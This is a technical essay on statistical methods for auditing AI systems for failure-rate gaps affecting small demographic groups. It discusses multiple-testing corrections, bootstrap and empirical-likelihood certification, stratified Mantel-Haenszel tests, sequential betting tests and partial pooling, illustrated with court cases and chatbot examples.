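Rubin (2024), in *Redundant multiple testing corrections*, argues that correcting for multiple tests is unnecessary when a researcher draws a separate conclusion about each hypothesis. If an auditor tests Welsh speakers at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly flagging them is 5%, however many other groups the auditor tests. This is a good argument for an organisation that asks only about its own members. It is much weaker for an auditor who tests 240 groups and publishes the three with the smallest p-values, because readers will want to know how many of those three differences are real.

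Frane explains that Bonferroni allows a conclusion about each hypothesis because it controls false alarms even when some of the gaps are real. The older objection that it can show that some groups differ, but not which ones, applies instead to a single overall test.

Researchers on health inequality worry that corrections hide real harm. Evidence for Action's *Common (mis)uses and ways forward in multiple comparison adjustments* points out that each comparison may have a strong rationale and important consequences, and that a correction could then wrongly suggest no differences. It recommends a joint test of whether all groups are equal, followed by uncorrected tests of each group if they are not. This may be reasonable for a few groups but not for 100. If one group has a gap large enough for the joint test to detect, uncorrected tests of the other 99 at the 5% level will produce about five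 false alarms on average.

In 2010, the Center for Corporate Equality convened 70 experts, who also considered which disparities deserve attention. Most recommended looking at statistical and practical significance together, but they could not agree on how to measure practical significance, according to two of the committee's organisers in HR Daily Advisor's *CCE Offers Report on Adverse Impact Analyses*. Using both criteria does little to prevent false alarms in small groups, where gaps due to chance look large.

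### Choosing the comparison group

The Pittsburgh case also depended on which age groups were compared. The company wanted to compare all workers over 40, the age at which the law's protection begins, with everyone younger. Smith allowed the plaintiffs to compare workers over 50 with all younger workers, including those in their forties. If an employer favours people in their forties, combining them with older workers can hide harm to the older ones. Three other appeals courts had rejected such claims.

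The company warned that plaintiffs could "gerrymander" age groups until they found a significant result. Smith thought judges could guard against this by checking whether a result holds at other age limits and whether the expert had a reason, independent of the data, for the limits used. An AI auditor can apply the same checks to any group with an adjustable boundary, such as "users who write short messages".

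The choice of comparison also determines the number of tests. Comparing every pair among 100 groups takes 4,950 tests, while comparing each group with a single reference group takes 100. The *meval* toolbox compares each group with people who differ from it on every attribute. It would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, leaving out younger men and older women. A significant gap could be due to sex alone or to age alone. Comparing women under 25 with everyone else requires no more tests and leaves nobody out, though it doesn't separate the effects of sex and age either.

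*meval* then applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 5%/*m*, the next with 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer groups, so there is little reason to use plain Bonferroni for flagging. In the ten-group audit above, it would still flag only A. The toolbox also lets users set a minimum group size, which reduces the number of tests but leaves the smallest groups untested.

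### Who gains from a correction

Corrections make findings rarer, which benefits whoever would be held responsible for them, such as an employer or an AI developer. A developer can increase this benefit by testing more groups. If it tests 90 groups that nobody is worried about along with ten that matter, the Bonferroni threshold falls tenfold, and the power for a group of 500 in the example drops from 74% to 56%. A critic of the system has the opposite incentive, and can run hundreds of uncorrected tests and publish the worst result. Publishing the groups, the comparison and the correction before the audit begins makes both tactics harder.

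The correction should also depend on what happens after a flag. If a developer only reads more conversations from each flagged group, false flags do little harm, and a false discovery rate of 10% or even 20% seems reasonable. A regulator deciding whether to fine the developer should use a stricter standard.

### Certifying every group together

Cherian and Candès limit the false discovery rate for flags, but for certificates they want a high probability that none is wrong. They therefore calculate bounds on the disparity that hold for all groups at once.

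An auditor can use a bootstrap to set one margin of error for all the groups. The bootstrap creates artificial datasets by sampling observations at random from the real one, with replacement. For each artificial dataset, the auditor recalculates every group's disparity, measures how much it differs from its value in the real data, and records only the largest difference. After several hundred rounds, the auditor sets the margin at the value that 95% of the recorded differences fall below. In 95% of audits, this margin should cover the largest error, and therefore the error for every group.

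Unlike Bonferroni, the bootstrap accounts for overlap between groups. If an artificial dataset contains many failures for women over 65, the failure rates for all women and for everyone over 65 rise too. Because these rates move together, the largest change among them is usually smaller than it would be if they moved independently, so the margin can be narrower.

Small groups cause a difficulty. Their rates move so much from one artificial dataset to the next that they would nearly always supply the largest movement. Every group would then get a margin wide enough for the smallest, and the bootstrap could not estimate that margin reliably. Cherian and Candès therefore give small groups less weight before they take the maximum, and reverse the weighting afterwards. In the version they recommend for most uses, the margin for a group with share *g* of the data is

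margin = *t* × max(*g*, *g*₀)^(3/2) / *g*²,

where *t* comes from the bootstrap and *g*₀ is a minimum share chosen by the auditor, such as 1%. Above that share, the margin grows in proportion to 1/√*g*, as ordinary sampling error does. Below it, the margin grows in proportion to 1/*g*², so halving the group makes the margin four times as wide. The table shows the effect when *g*₀ is 1%.

| Group's share of the data | Margin, relative to a group with a 10% share | Increase due to sampling error alone |
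|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5% | 12.6 times | 4.5 times |
| 0.1% | 316 times | 10 times |

The extra width is needed for the bootstrap to work for all the groups at once. In practice, the method can rarely certify a group far below the minimum share, though an auditor with a very large dataset can choose a lower minimum.

Cherian and Candès's main example of certification uses simulated data and a model that predicts a range for each answer. The ranges should contain the true answer 90% of the time on average, but they could do worse for some inputs. The input runs from 0 to 5, and the groups are all 1,275 intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. They used 4,000 points to certify, with 95% confidence, that the ranges contain the true answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83% in every interval of length 2. These guarantees are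 useful given how many overlapping groups there are, but groups of this size are not small, since even an interval of length 1 covers a fifth of the input's span.

The guarantee also holds only for large samples. In further simulations with 100 to 400 observations, bounds that should all have held at once 90% of the time did so only 81% to 87% of the time. With 1,600 observations, they did so 88% to 91% of the time. Power was sometimes very low. In a test with 1,600 observations and the same kind of prediction ranges, the method certified only 5.5% of the intervals it should have certified.

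### Flagging groups in the COMPAS data

Cherian and Candès tested their flagging method on data from 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts how likely American defendants are to reoffend. A false positive is a person rated high-risk who did not reoffend within two years. They divided people by race, sex and age, and looked for groups with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above the average. They give the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another.

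An audit that limited the false discovery rate to 10% flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among African-American defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the younger groups, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

The method calculates a p-value for each group and then applies Benjamini-Hochberg. Each p-value comes from a normal approximation, with the bootstrap used to estimate how much the group's disparity varies. Cherian and Candès prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups don't overlap, or if each outcome is either a success or a failure, as in most AI audits. The proof also assumes that the target is known and that no group's share approaches zero. In tests on census data that broke some of these assumptions, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit.

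The bootstrap formula is less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose a group has two failures in 50 conversations and the usual rate is 0.1%. The formula gives a p-value of about 0.09, while the exact p-value is 0.0012. The formula's p-value is too high because it estimates the variation from the two observed failures, even though two would be very unlikely at the usual rate. An auditor can avoid this by calculating exact p-values and applying Benjamini-Hochberg to those.

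### Empirical likelihood audits

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood. This method first gives every observation the same weight. To judge whether a given disparity is plausible, it then calculates how much the weights would have to change for the data to show that disparity, with a larger change meaning the disparity is less plausible. In large samples, the size of the change follows a known distribution, so the auditor doesn't need to resample.

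*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared empirical likelihood with the bootstrap in simulations with two, five or ten groups. The 95% confidence regions from empirical likelihood contained the true disparities 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. A simplified version, which measures changes in the weights by squared distance, was slightly less accurate with ten groups and 2,000 observations. With ten groups and 4,000 observations, a set of simulations took just over two seconds with the simplified version, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood and about 50 minutes with the bootstrap.

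These simulations had about 200 or more observations per group, and the theory requires each group's share and variance to stay away from zero. The method breaks down for a group with no recorded failures, because reweighting 50 successes cannot produce a positive failure rate. The interval then shrinks to zero, which gives the same false certainty as the Wald formula.

Tang and colleagues also use the word "certified" too loosely. They certify a system as fair whenever the test fails to find a significant disparity, so a developer could improve its chances of certification by collecting less data. A certificate in Cherian and Candès's sense requires enough data to rule out a disparity above the limit.

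### Audits with a tolerated gap

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) test whether the true gap is larger than the auditor is willing to accept. Cherian and Candès had already allowed for a tolerance in their flags. Tang, Xie and Zhu add a strict test for formal findings and two more sensitive tests for early warnings. They call a formal finding "violation certification", which means flagging a group, not certifying that it is safe.

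The strict test improves on the t-test, a standard test of averages, mainly when the data are skewed. One simulation split 1,000 observations into 26 groups of about 38 each, and every group's gap exceeded the tolerance by the same small amount. With skewed data, the strict test found 60% of the violations and the t-test found 28%. When every gap was within the tolerance, the strict test raised a false flag in at most 5% of audits.

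The early-warning tests raised false flags much more often, with at least one in up to 40% of audits for one version and 90% for the other. The more sensitive version also found more real violations. In a simulation with normally distributed data where half the groups exceeded the tolerance, it found 58% of those groups, compared with 19% for the strict test. Its share of false flags was also higher, at 16% compared with 4%.

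Part of the early-warning statistic compares two halves of the same group's data. That comparison contains no information about whether the group fares worse than other groups, yet it is designed to raise an alarm about 5% of the time. An auditor who wants more warnings would probably do better to run the strict test with a looser threshold.

The strict test's results for groups of 38 are encouraging, but the simulations used continuous measurements as outcomes rather than rare failures. The proofs again require large samples, and the guarantee for many groups applies only if the groups don't overlap. In an analysis of women in the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues left out six groups with fewer than eight people.

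Tang and colleagues also reanalysed how often COMPAS's high-risk ratings proved correct. They found with 90% confidence that the rate was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, compared with Cherian and Candès's bound of 1.87 points. They present this as a stronger result, but they used 2,174 people and the earlier analysis used 2,525, so the difference between the bounds may not be due to the method.

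For the smallest groups, exact confidence limits with a Bonferroni correction are safer because they don't rely on large samples. If a chatbot has no failures in 500 conversations with a group, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.6%. For 95% confidence that the limits for 100 groups all hold, the correction uses a 99.95% confidence level for each group, which raises this group's limit to 1.5%. For a group with no failures in 50 conversations, the limit rises from 5.8% to 14.1%.

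## Combining years, sites and model versions

Small groups produce little data in any one period, so auditors may want to combine several periods. If a chatbot has 50 conversations a month with a small group, a monthly test has about a 40% chance of detecting the tenfold gap used as an example so far. A single test on a year's 600 conversations has a 94% chance. Boston's hair tests show the same effect. Some years had no significant gap by any test, but the gap over all eight years combined would rarely arise by chance.

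Simply adding together data from different years, sites and model versions can also mislead. The group may have used a different version of the system from everyone else, or a few people may account for most of the data. The system may also have changed so much that last year's failures are little help in estimating this year's.

### A gap that neither version has

Suppose a company runs two versions of a chatbot. Version A fails in 1% of conversations and version B in 5%, whoever the user is. Members of a small group mostly use B, perhaps because they have older phones, while most other people use A.

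| | Failures in the group | Failures among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 of 100 (1%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| Version B | 45 of 900 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Both versions | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) | 140 of 10,000 (1.4%) |

When the two versions' data are combined, the group's failure rate is more than three times everyone else's, a gap of 7.5 standard deviations in a Z-test. Yet within each version, the group's failure rate is the same as everyone else's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data are separated into parts.

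The paradox can also hide a real gap. Suppose the group's failure rate is 2% on version A and 10% on version B, while everyone else's is 1% on A and 5% on B. If the group has 900 conversations with A and 100 with B, its overall rate is 2.8%. If everyone else has 1,000 with A and 9,000 with B, their overall rate is 4.6%, so the group appears to experience fewer failures even though its rate is higher on both versions.

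Statisticians call each part a stratum, which could be a version, a year, a site or a language. Adding up the strata can mislead in this way only if both the failure rate and the group's share of the data differ between strata. In Boston, Black officers took between 26% and 30% of the tests every year, so adding up the years could not distort the comparison much.

The comparison within versions isn't always the right one. People in the first example meet failures three times as often as other users, so a regulator should conclude that the company serves them worse, even though a developer can conclude that the model doesn't respond differently to them. The auditor should report both results, especially when the company decided who would get which version.

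### Comparing people within each stratum

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the groups separately in each stratum and then combines the comparisons. Suppose that in one stratum the group has *x* failures in *n* observations and everyone else has *y* failures in *m*. Let *t* be the total number of failures and *N* the total number of observations. If group membership made no difference, then

expected failures in the group = *nt* / *N*,

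variance = *nmt*(*N* − *t*) / [*N*²(*N* − 1)].

The auditor adds up the observed failures, the expected failures and the variances over all strata, and calculates

Z = (total observed − total expected) / √(total variance).

The method also gives a common odds ratio, which estimates the size of the gap on the assumption that it is the same in every stratum:

common odds ratio = sum of [*x*(*m* − *y*) / *N*] ÷ sum of [*y*(*n* − *x*) / *N*].

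For the two chatbot versions in the table, the common odds ratio is exactly 1 and Z is 0, so the false gap disappears, but the gap in Boston remains.

| Year | Positive tests among Black officers | Expected if race made no difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 2001 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2002 | 15 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 2003 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 2004 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
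| 2005 | 3 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| 2006 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| All years | 55 | 23.5 | 4.9 |

The expected total is higher than the 12 given earlier because that figure was based on the white officers' rate, while this one spreads each year's positive tests over everyone tested. The variances add up to 16.9, so Z is 31.5 / 4.1, or 7.7 standard deviations. Simple addition gives almost the same result, with 7.5 standard deviations and an odds ratio of 4.8.

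A stratum adds nothing to either sum if it has no failures, or if it contains only group members or only non-members. An auditor who splits the data by version, site, language and week may discard most of the evidence without noticing. Someone could also do this deliberately to hide a gap. The normal approximation is also unreliable when the total variance is small, for the reasons given earlier, so an exact version of the test is safer.

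### Whether the gap is the same in every stratum

A common odds ratio can hide important differences. If a group does worse on one version and better on another, the two gaps may cancel out. The Breslow-Day test checks whether the strata differ by more than chance would explain. For each stratum, the auditor finds the number of failures *e* that would produce exactly the common odds ratio, given the stratum's totals:

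*e*(*m* − *t* + *e*) / [(*n* − *e*)(*t* − *e*)] = common odds ratio.

The test then adds up the squared differences between observed and fitted failures, each divided by its variance:

sum of (*x* − *e*)² × [1/*e* + 1/(*n* − *e*) + 1/(*t* − *e*) + 1/(*m* − *t* + *e*)].

If the true odds ratio is the same in every stratum, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of strata minus one.

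The yearly odds ratios in Boston range from 2.4 to 9.9, but chance could explain this variation. The chi-squared sum is 3.7 with seven degrees of freedom, and if the true odds ratio were the same every year, chance would produce a larger value about 80% of the time. In 2002, the year with the highest odds ratio, there were 15 positive tests among Black officers, which is fairly close to the 12.3 that the common odds ratio predicts.

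This doesn't prove the gap was constant, because the Breslow-Day test has low power. If the true odds ratio had doubled halfway through the eight years, from about 3.5 to 7, the test would have had only about a 13% chance of detecting it. Comparing the first four years with the last four would have raised that chance to about 30%. An auditor who suspects a particular change, such as a new model version, should therefore test for that change rather than for any difference among the strata.

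### The Massachusetts police exams

American courts have debated which data can be combined. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence*, Black and Hispanic police officers sued Boston and several smaller Massachusetts employers over exams for promotion to sergeant. A state agency wrote the exams, and the smaller employers all used the same one in any given year. Most of these employers had only about 40 to 50 candidates, according to the law firm Ancel Glink (2015), and experts testified that adverse impact ratios can be unstable in samples of fewer than 400. The officers therefore combined results across towns and years.

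The trial judge, George O'Toole, rejected this in 2014, and the case against the smaller employers failed as a result. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2015), which supported the officers' appeal, lists his reasons. Each city could promote only its own officers. Candidates in different cities might differ because of how the cities had originally hired and trained them. Combining cities could also create a false gap through Simpson's paradox, and combining years could distort the results because some people took the exam more than once.

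The Department of Justice replied that the towns had used the same test in the same way. It argued that differences in hiring or training were no reason to reject pooling, because they would affect all candidates in a town equally. This argument fails if pooling means simply adding the towns' results together. In the chatbot example, version B is worse for everyone who uses it, and that creates the false gap. But the argument is a good one for combining comparisons made within each town. A footnote in the brief mentions the Mantel-Haenszel test as one way to do this.

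The International Municipal Lawyers Association (2015) and other groups defended the ruling with an example of five cities that each have one vacancy. Four of the cities have a single qualified candidate, who is white. The fifth has four qualified candidates, all from minorities. Every city fills its vacancy, so all four white candidates are promoted, but only one of the four minority candidates is. The totals violate the four-fifths rule even though no city had candidates from both groups to choose between.

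The example is a good objection to adding up the totals, but the Mantel-Haenszel test avoids the problem. Each city contains only one group and so contributes nothing to the test, which correctly gives no evidence either way.

The First Circuit never had to settle the dispute. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (Kayatta, 2016), it upheld the judgment for Boston because the city's exam was a valid way to choose sergeants, even though the exam had a clear disparate impact. All parties had agreed that a ruling for Boston would also decide the other employers' cases.

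### When strata belong together

Another Boston case shows how much can depend on combining just two exams. Ten Black sergeants challenged the exam for promotion to lieutenant. In 2005 the city promoted 2 of 23 minority candidates and 25 of 104 white candidates, and in 2008 it promoted 5 of 26 and 28 of 65. Neither gap in promotion rates was significant by a two-sided Fisher's test, though 2008 came very close (p = 0.052). The Mantel-Haenszel test on both exams gives 2.7 standard deviations, or 2.5 with the usual correction for small numbers, which would be significant. (This ignores the fact that some people took both exams.)

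In *Smith v. City of Boston* (2015), Judge Young refused to combine results from different years' exams because the questions, average scores and candidates differed, and because the plaintiffs could no longer bring a claim over the 2005 exam. The differences alone don't rule out a stratified test, which compares each candidate only with others who took the same exam.

Young's objection to how the plaintiffs' expert chose the data is more useful to auditors. The expert seemed to combine the exams only when a single one did not give a strong enough result. Doing this gives two chances to find a significant gap, which raises the false alarm rate above 5%. Young also asked why the expert should stop at 2005 rather than include exams from the 1990s or 1980s. An auditor can answer a similar question only with a rule chosen in advance, such as "all versions since the last change to the speech model".

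Young found a disparate impact anyway, partly because other measures gave clearer results. In 2008, the p-values were 0.004 for the gap in pass rates and 0.0015 for the gap in average scores. Scores provide more information than promotions, which only divide candidates into two groups. An AI auditor with too few failures could compare a finer measure, such as word error rate, before borrowing data from other years. But a gap in word errors doesn't establish a gap in a rarer and more serious failure, such as invented text.

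A common test for pooling data is whether the people and the selection process are reasonably similar, or "similarly situated" in employment analysts' terms. Gabbard and Dunleavy apply this test in a 2014 note on the Lopez ruling, written for DCI Consulting, a firm that advises employers. They warn that combining dissimilar groups can hide or exaggerate a gap, and that employers should not choose groupings to mask adverse impact.

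Whether to combine two sites also depends on who is accountable for the result. If twenty hospitals use the same speech recogniser with the same settings, combining their data is the best way to learn whether it fails more often for people with aphasia. But one hospital may have better microphones than the others, and the combined result won't show whether that hospital has a problem. The towns in Lopez had a reasonable objection to combining results, because they had not written the exam but would have had to replace it. Partial pooling is a compromise that weights a site's own data against data from the others.

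### Counting the same person many times

Most statistical tests assume that observations are independent, meaning that one doesn't help to predict another. In Boston, an officer who tested negative one year may have been more likely to test negative the next. The city raised this objection late and based it on a one-sentence footnote in an expert's report. The First Circuit noted that a proper analysis would have to consider hiring, layoffs and how well one year's result predicted the next.

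The objection could not have helped the city. Even if the eight yearly results were perfectly correlated, the variance of their total would be at most eight times as large as if they were independent. That would divide the 7.7 standard deviations by √8, leaving 2.7, which is still significant at the 1% level. The actual increase in variance was probably much smaller, because officers who tested positive usually faced dismissal or a long suspension, so few could have contributed many positive tests.

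AI data can be much more dependent than this. If each person contributes *k* observations, and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same person, then

effective sample size = number of observations / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the actual data. In the Whisper study described earlier, each speaker contributed about 30 segments. A correlation of 0.02 between segments from the same speaker would raise the study's p-value from 0.019 to about 0.06.

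Repeated answers to the same prompt have the same problem. Suppose a tester writes 50 prompts in a dialect and samples 20 answers to each. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. Sampling a million answers to the same 50 prompts would raise this effective sample size only to about 100, while adding new prompts would increase it without limit.

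An auditor who doesn't know the correlation can use a clustered standard error, which estimates its effect from the data. For each user, the auditor takes the number of failures minus the number expected at the group's average rate, and calls this *r*. Then

clustered standard error = √(sum of *r*² over all users) / number of observations.

If 50 users have ten conversations each and five of the 500 conversations fail, the estimated failure rate is 1%. If the failures affected five different users, the clustered standard error is 0.42 percentage points, close to the ordinary standard error of 0.44. If all five affected one user, the clustered standard error is 0.99 points, and the 500 conversations give only about as much precision as 100 independent ones.

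With so few failures, no standard error is very reliable, so it may be better to count affected users. If the usual failure rate is 0.1%, five or more failures in 500 independent conversations would have a p-value of about 0.0002. But all five could come from one person's unusual request, which is worth fixing but is not evidence about the group. If the 500 conversations came from 50 users with ten each, and failures outside the group are scattered at random across conversations, about 1% of such users would have at least one failure. One or more of the 50 users would then be affected by chance 39% of the time.

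### After a model update

A developer can replace an AI model overnight, unlike an employer's exam, which may stay in use for years. Stratifying by version accounts for updates that change the failure rate for everyone. But if an update changes the gap between groups, the combined result is an average over versions, most of which are no longer in use.

Suppose a group has 500 conversations with each of five successive versions, and everyone else's failure rate stays at 0.1%. The group has ten failures over the first four versions and none with the fifth. Across all five versions, that is ten failures where a 0.1% rate would produce 2.5 on average, with a p-value of about 0.0003. An auditor who reported only this combined result would flag the group, although all ten failures came from retired versions.

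The developer can't claim to have fixed the problem either. If the group's earlier failure rate of 0.5% had continued, there would still have been an 8% chance of no failures in 500 conversations, compared with 61% if the rate had fallen to 0.1%. The data suggest an improvement but don't establish one. Rejecting the old rate at the 5% level would take about 600 conversations without a failure.

Either side in a dispute may want to combine versions for one purpose and separate them for another. In the hair test case, the plaintiffs combined eight years of results as if they came from a single test, then argued that Boston had to defend more than a dozen versions of that test separately. The First Circuit rejected this as unfairly inconsistent. A developer who cites the safety record of earlier versions to reassure customers should likewise expect auditors to count those versions' failures.

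### Checking results as they arrive

Developers can check for a gap after every conversation instead of waiting for the end of the year. With an ordinary test, each check is another chance for a false alarm, and someone free to choose when to stop, or which test to use, can often find a significant result. In the lieutenants' case, the city promoted two more sergeants after the plaintiffs' expert had written his report, and the p-value for promotions was 0.052. He then switched from a two-sided test to a one-sided one, which gave 0.027.

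In the chatbot example, an auditor who runs an exact test after every conversation and flags the group at the first p-value below 5% has about an 11% chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 conversations, compared with 1.9% for a single test at the end. With repeated testing, the chance of a false alarm keeps rising as long as the monitoring continues.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks. One way to build them is to imagine betting against the claim that there is no gap. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains the idea for medical trials. The analyst starts with $1, bets as patients enrol, and uses the current balance as the measure of evidence. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check at any time and flag the group when the balance reaches $20,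 with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts.

For the chatbot, the auditor could bet that the group's failure rate is 1% and not the usual 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the balance by 1% / 0.1%, or 10. Each successful conversation multiplies it by 99% / 99.9%, or about 0.991. At the usual failure rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1.

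The balance passes $20 if two failures occur within the first 179 conversations, or three within the first 435. The table compares the betting test's chance of detecting a true rate of 1% with that of a single exact test at the end.

| Conversations from the group | One exact test at the end | Betting test, checked after every conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 66% |
| 500 | 88% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% |

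The betting test has less power at every sample size, but it often finishes sooner. Half the time, it flags the group within about 170 conversations. Its chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 conversations is a little over 2%.

The balance after each bet is an e-value, meaning any non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. According to *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), analysts can multiply e-values from successive observations, while combining p-values over time usually requires special corrections.

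The auditor must choose how high a failure rate to bet on. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* compares this choice to planning a trial around an expected effect. A bet on 1% loses money if the group's true rate is 0.2%, because failures come too rarely to make up for the small losses between them. A bet on 0.2% would detect that doubling after about 8,000 conversations on average. An auditor who doesn't know how large the gap might be can split the dollar between the two bets.

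Chugg and colleagues applied this approach to fairness audits in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). They argue that auditors should prefer sequential tests to fixed ones because sequential tests let them monitor data continuously and stop when the evidence is strong enough. They also prove that their test will eventually detect a real gap if data keep arriving, and they bound the average time this takes. Detection may still take a long time for a small group, since sequential tests don't create extra data.

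The chatbot example assumes that the usual failure rate is known and constant. If it isn't, the auditor can pair each conversation from the group with one from another user. The balance grows if only the group's conversation fails and shrinks if only the other one does. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* uses this kind of bet, which is fair whenever both groups have the same failure rate, whatever that rate is. If both conversations in a pair come from the same model version, an update that makes the chatbot worse for everyone won't cause false alarms. But each win can at most double the balance, so the auditor needs at least five failures in the group to reach $20.

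Model updates cause a different problem for a long-running bet. After 500 conversations without a failure, the dollar in the first example has shrunk to about one cent. If the next version fails the group more often, the balance must first recover from those losses before it can raise an alarm. Starting a new dollar for each version solves this but adds another 5% chance of a false alarm each time. An auditor who expects five versions can instead put 20 cents on each and flag the group when the combined balance reaches $20. Detecting a gap that appears in the fifth version then takes only about 50% more conversations than it would with a full dollar.

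Monitoring many groups still requires a correction for multiple tests. With 100 groups and a Bonferroni correction, each balance has to reach $2,000 instead of $20.

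## Estimating a small group's rate with data from other groups

Twenty conversations provide little evidence about a group's failure rate, but other groups may have similar rates. Partial pooling estimates a group's rate from its own data and other groups' data, giving more weight to the group's own data when there is more of it. Pooled estimates are usually more accurate on average, but they can be badly wrong for a group that is unlike the others, which is the kind of group an auditor is trying to find.

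### A prior worth 200 conversations

Suppose a chatbot fails in about 1% of conversations across many groups, and the groups' true rates seldom stray far from that. An auditor can express this belief as a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of earlier failures and successes. With 2 failures and 198 successes, the prior is worth 200 conversations at a rate of 1%. The auditor then adds the group's own results:

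estimated rate = (2 + failures) / (200 + conversations).

A beta-binomial model combines a group's own data with a prior based on other groups. For example, if a group has one failure in 20 conversations, its raw rate is 5%. With a prior equivalent to 2 failures in 200 conversations, the pooled estimate is 3/220, or 1.4%. The group's own data have a weight of 20/220, or 9%, in this estimate. With 2,000 conversations, they would have a weight of 91%. The estimate depends heavily on the strength of the prior, which is the number of conversations it is equivalent to.

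| Prior strength, in conversations at 1% | One failure in 20 | Two failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw rate) | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Auditors usually estimate the prior's strength from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. They measure how much the observed rates vary between groups and subtract the variation that chance would produce. If little is left, the groups seem alike and the prior becomes strong. But 30 groups with 20 conversations each and an average failure rate of 1% have only about six failures in total, far too few to show how much the true rates vary.

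A hierarchical Bayesian model, such as the one Bowyer and colleagues tested on clustered questions, treats the strength of pooling as unknown and averages over plausible values. Their simpler method for a single set of questions starts from a uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data. That prior suits benchmark scores, but with one failure in 20 it gives an estimate of 9%, which is further from 1% than the raw rate of 5%.

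### When the group really is different

Suppose one group's true failure rate is 10%, and its 20 conversations include two failures, the expected number. The raw rate then equals the true rate. The pooled estimate is 4/220, or 1.8%, and its 95% interval of 0.5% to 4.0% excludes the true rate. An exact 95% interval from the group's own data runs from 1.2% to 31.7%.

The prior causes this error. Under a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 198, the chance that a group's rate exceeds 10% is about one in 55 million, so the auditor has practically ruled out a rate that high before seeing the group's data. More data correct the estimate slowly. After 16 failures in 160 conversations, an observed rate of 10%, the estimate would still be only 5%.

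If the groups' true rates follow the prior, though, pooling reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error for a group of 20 from 2.2 percentage points to 0.67. But an auditor who ignored the data and estimated every group's rate at 1% would have a typical error of 0.70 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from disregarding the group's own conversations.

Pooling also makes outliers harder to flag. If the usual rate is 1%, two failures in 20 have an exact p-value of 0.017, so a test at the 5% level would flag a group with a true rate of 10% about 61% of the time. If an auditor instead requires a 95% probability, under the pooled model, that the group's rate exceeds 1%, flagging the group takes at least four failures, which would happen 13% of the time.

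A Bonferroni correction for 100 groups would also require four failures. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who present *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, say one advantage of modeling all the groups together is that it needs no separate correction for multiple tests. Pooling reduces false alarms, but here it reduces power as much as the correction would, and the protection depends on the prior being roughly right.

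An auditor who suspects that some groups are outliers can include them in the prior. Suppose 99 groups in 100 follow the original prior and one has a failure rate of 10%. If a group has two failures in 20 conversations, the chance that it is an outlier is one in eight, and its estimated rate is 2.8%. With ten failures in 100 conversations, the chance is 95% and the estimate is 9.7%, compared with 4.0% under the original prior. The prior with outliers seems a better default for anyone looking for a concentration of failures, although the auditor has to guess how common outliers are and how high their failure rates are.

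### Structured regression for crossed groups

Pulling every group towards one average wastes information. The six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes records have something in common with other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues uses these overlaps:

estimate = baseline + effects of gender, age and ethnicity + effects of other features + an effect for this group alone.

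For the 32 groups in the diabetes data, there are 10 terms for single attributes, 32 for individual groups and 7 for other features, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. That makes 49 effects to estimate from 32 raw rates, so the method needs a penalty on large effects. It uses the lasso, which chooses the effects that minimise

sum over groups of [(estimate − raw rate)² / variance] + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the effects.

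If λ is zero, the estimates equal the raw rates, and if it is very large, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on nine tenths of the data, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. They calculate each group's variance as a common value divided by its size. This matters when failures are rare, because a group with none would otherwise appear to have no variance and get unlimited weight.

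The penalty tends to set an effect to zero unless the data clearly support it, and small groups have little weight in the sum. The estimate for a small group therefore depends mostly on the separate effects of its attributes, which are assumed to be additive. If a system works well for women and for people over 80 but badly for women over 80, data from a handful of patients probably won't reveal the problem. The EEOC makes a similar assumption about the effects of race and sex.

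Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow because the lasso reduces random variation by introducing some bias. Herlihy and colleagues therefore fit a second regression that penalises only the effects the lasso dropped. They then compute the interval by bootstrapping the whole procedure, resampling the differences between the fitted and observed values.

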